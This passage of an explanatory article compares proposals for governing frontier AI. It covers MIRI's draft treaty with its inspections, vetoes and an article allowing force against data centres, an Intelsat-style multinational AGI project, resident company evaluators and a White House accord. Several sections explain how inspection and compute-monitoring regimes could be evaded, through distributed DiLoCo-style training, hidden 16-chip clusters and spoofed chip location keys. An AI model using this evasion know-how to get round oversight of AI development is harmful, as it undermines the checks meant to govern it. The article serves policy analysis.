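Protecting secrets would be another obstacle, because Chinese officials would work inside New Carlisle, close to Claude's weights, and American officials would work inside Horinger. The draft allows less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive facilities. This would protect secrets, but those are also the facilities where each government would have the strongest reason to hide a forbidden project.

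### Who could block an inspection

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

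These rules make it much easier to prevent a run than to stop one. Chinese inspectors could keep an American run from starting by refusing to sign. Once the run had started, the technical body could order a pause, but read literally, the rules would let the United States veto the order.

The same problem affects surprise inspections. If someone produces credible evidence of a secret site, a country can request a "challenge inspection", and the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another country may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, while smaller countries could not. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of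 the convention's council votes to stop it.

If a host still refused entry, the council could call for sanctions or demand that the country give up AI hardware. Either step against the two council members would also require consensus. Article XII is the rule that would really bind them. It lets any member state act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That state should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, but it may then use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other members promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

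That promise would be hard to keep. A government whose data centre had been bombed would probably deny that the evidence was credible, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that clear rules reduce the chance of misunderstanding. Clear rules might help against a small country, but if China or the United States attacked the other's data centre, it could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to make less likely.

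A host government could also seize a site by expelling the inspectors and taking over the machines. The draft treats this like any other violation, punishable by sanctions and possibly force. A country that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. For the United States, that would mean losing most of the AI computing capacity that Epoch tracks. A government determined to leave would be unlikely to accept these terms.

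One proposal is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently disable them. Another is to make chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Either method would give a government a way to respond to a broken promise without bombing. But the switches would be an attractive target for hackers, and in a crisis over Taiwan each side might be tempted to use them first.

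Such an agreement would give two governments a list of nearly all the world's important AI chips, with inspectors beside most of them. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse this, but argue that without an agreement superintelligence might be controlled by "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Their argument works as long as the ban holds, because nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse. But if the agreement collapsed, each government would know exactly where the chips on its territory were, and the owners would already be used to having officials on site.

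### A project owned by several countries

Other researchers expect governments to build very powerful AI and want several governments to build it together. They usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person. People most often suggest modelling such a project on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, a satellite company, is a better model because AGI's main uses are likely to be commercial rather than military or scientific.

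Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and had 81 members by 1973. Governments signed one agreement on its basic structure, and the bodies that paid for the satellites signed another on money and operations. In most countries the paying body was a communications ministry, but the United States used COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Votes depended on investment. COMSAT began with about 61% of the votes, and a later agreement limited any one member to 40%.

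Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that would have a monopoly on developing AGI and be designed to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes based on their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of the chips and model weights among themselves.

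With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that needed a simple majority, including whether to start or stop a run. Its partners could advise and perhaps inspect, but not outvote it. If important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from its partners, who could block a decision if about 70% of their combined votes opposed it. The size of the required majority therefore matters more than whether the United States holds 52% or 48% of the votes.

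An American president could also ignore the votes and seize the machines on American soil. Dividing the chips and weights among countries is meant to protect against this. If half the chips were abroad, the president would get only the other half. If several countries each held part of the key to the stored weights, the president couldn't decrypt them without help. But copies in use at a seized site would already be decrypted, so they might still be exposed.

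The US government would have to give up a lot of freedom to join the project, but it would get help with the cost and cooperation from countries that make essential chip equipment. Forethought also hopes that a temporary monopoly would let the project slow down when safety work needed more time.

A monopoly would also remove some outside checks. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can take over a private company that is becoming too powerful. Nobody can do that to a government's own project, but other countries can threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they get access to the model. A consortium would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside. Its members would have to check one another, so how they vote would matter.

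Secrets would also be harder to keep in a project with many members. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology spreading from such a project, and that this alone could rule the idea out. Giving more governments real access would increase the number of people who could stop a plotter, but also the number who could copy the model weights.

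### Resident evaluators and the White House accord

The companies' own proposal is much more modest. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

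An evaluator working inside a company could see a model before release and might notice dangerous behaviour during training. Because the evaluator would be based at the developer rather than at a data centre, one team could follow Anthropic's work at all six of its sites. An inspector at New Carlisle would see the chips but might not know what the same model was doing in Memphis. However, the evaluator would depend on the developer's records, while the inspector could check whether extra machines were running.

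American law already puts resident inspectors in private businesses, as Scher and colleagues note. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. Meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present, so the inspectors can stop production by leaving. Evaluators working at Anthropic's invitation have no such power. If the company refused to stop a run, they could complain to its board, resign or, if their contracts allowed it, go to officials or the press. Anthropic could also end the arrangement.

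A host government could keep evaluators out of a site by refusing them visas, but they might still get the developer's data from another country. If the government seized the site, the evaluators could do little more than report what had happened.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an "accord on super intelligence", which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

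The accord extends outside checking from two developers to most of the leading American ones, but an auditor who visits to check procedures may see much less than an evaluator who works at the developer every day. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use at the largest sites, and they did not sign the accord. An auditor at OpenAI would therefore have no right under it to enter Oracle's halls at Abilene.

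The proposals give different people the power to stop a run or look inside:

| | MIRI's draft | Joint project | Resident evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a run? | American or Chinese inspectors, before it starts | The members, by vote | The company |
| Who can see inside? | International staff and both countries' inspectors | Members' representatives, under the project's security rules | The evaluators, as far as the company allows |
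| Who has a veto? | The United States and China | The United States on a simple majority; its partners too if the rule is two thirds | Nobody outside the company |
| What if the host refuses entry? | Sanctions, then possibly force | Members withhold money, parts or their share of the keys | The evaluators work elsewhere or speak out |
| What if the host seizes the site? | The same | It gets the chips there, and perhaps the weights in use | The evaluators can only report it |

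### Does large training still need few sites?

Inspection at a few buildings works best if a developer has to put all its training chips in one place. The usual reason it would have to is that the network between distant sites is too slow. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-weight model at two distant sites, and each site sends the other its corrections to the weights after every step, at two bytes per weight. That is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the chips need only ten seconds to compute a step, they would be idle nearly all the time.

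In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way around this:

1. Each group of chips gets its own copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains alone for several hundred steps.
3. The groups then compare how far their weights have moved and average the changes.
4. Every group continues from the averaged model.

With eight groups, the method worked about as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. In the example above, the sites would exchange two terabytes after 5,000 seconds of work, and the 160-second transfer would add only 3% to the time. But the experiment used small models, so the method may not work as well for the largest ones.

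The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s ran at once, spread across three continents. Training on a trillion words and word fragments took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations (six per weight for each word or fragment). That is six times the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, but 6% of the level at which it would ban training.

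Each of those groups was below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and defined a cluster to include chips in any location that work together over a network. The draft also bans research into training methods that would let people evade monitoring. These rules would make such a run illegal, but they wouldn't make it easy to find.

A hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If they lost no time to communication, they could together reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 7.3 days. In practice they would be slower, and the organisers would have to buy 1,600 chips without attracting attention, which a determined government could probably do. But the clusters would have only about a thousandth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so they could not compete with today's frontier developers. They would be a serious danger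 mainly if much better algorithms appeared, or if the frontier developers had stopped.

Large companies can also split a training run across several of their own campuses. Google said in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained its largest model on chips in more than one data centre. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so they can work on the same training job. Splitting a run this way makes less difference to inspectors, who can visit each campus. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, since many sites can produce answers while one updates the model.

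Large training runs need a great many chips, but the chips don't strictly have to be at one site. Using a single site is still easier and cheaper. An inspection system has to track both the chips and the connections between them, because inspecting only the largest data centres would leave some ways to evade it.

Multi-site training would also weaken host governments' power over a training run. If eight equal sites share a run and one government closes its site, the developer loses an eighth of its computing power and continues from the last version of the model averaged across the sites. The run would be hard to stop unless several host governments acted together or the developer was ordered to stop. Spreading a run across more sites therefore wouldn't make it harder to seize power if one company's managers still controlled the whole run.

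### Checking where the chips are

A less intrusive idea is to have each chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Given the speed of signals in optical fibre, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 km from the server. A smuggler can only slow the reply down, but could still cheat by copying the key out of the chip, so the hardware has to protect the key.

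Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on controlled chips before export. Exporters would also have to report chips found somewhere other than their intended destination. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Location checks would help most against smuggling. They would show that G42's processors were still in Abu Dhabi, for example, but not who was renting them or whether they were training a model. A licence condition can require the operator to report both. Checks on what a chip is doing would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five more years for versions that could withstand a capable state, though they think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if someone was already tracking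 them.

Someone would have to find those chips first. An owner who wants to hide a chip can refuse to install the software, and an American law would not reach the Ascend chips that Huawei makes and uses in China.
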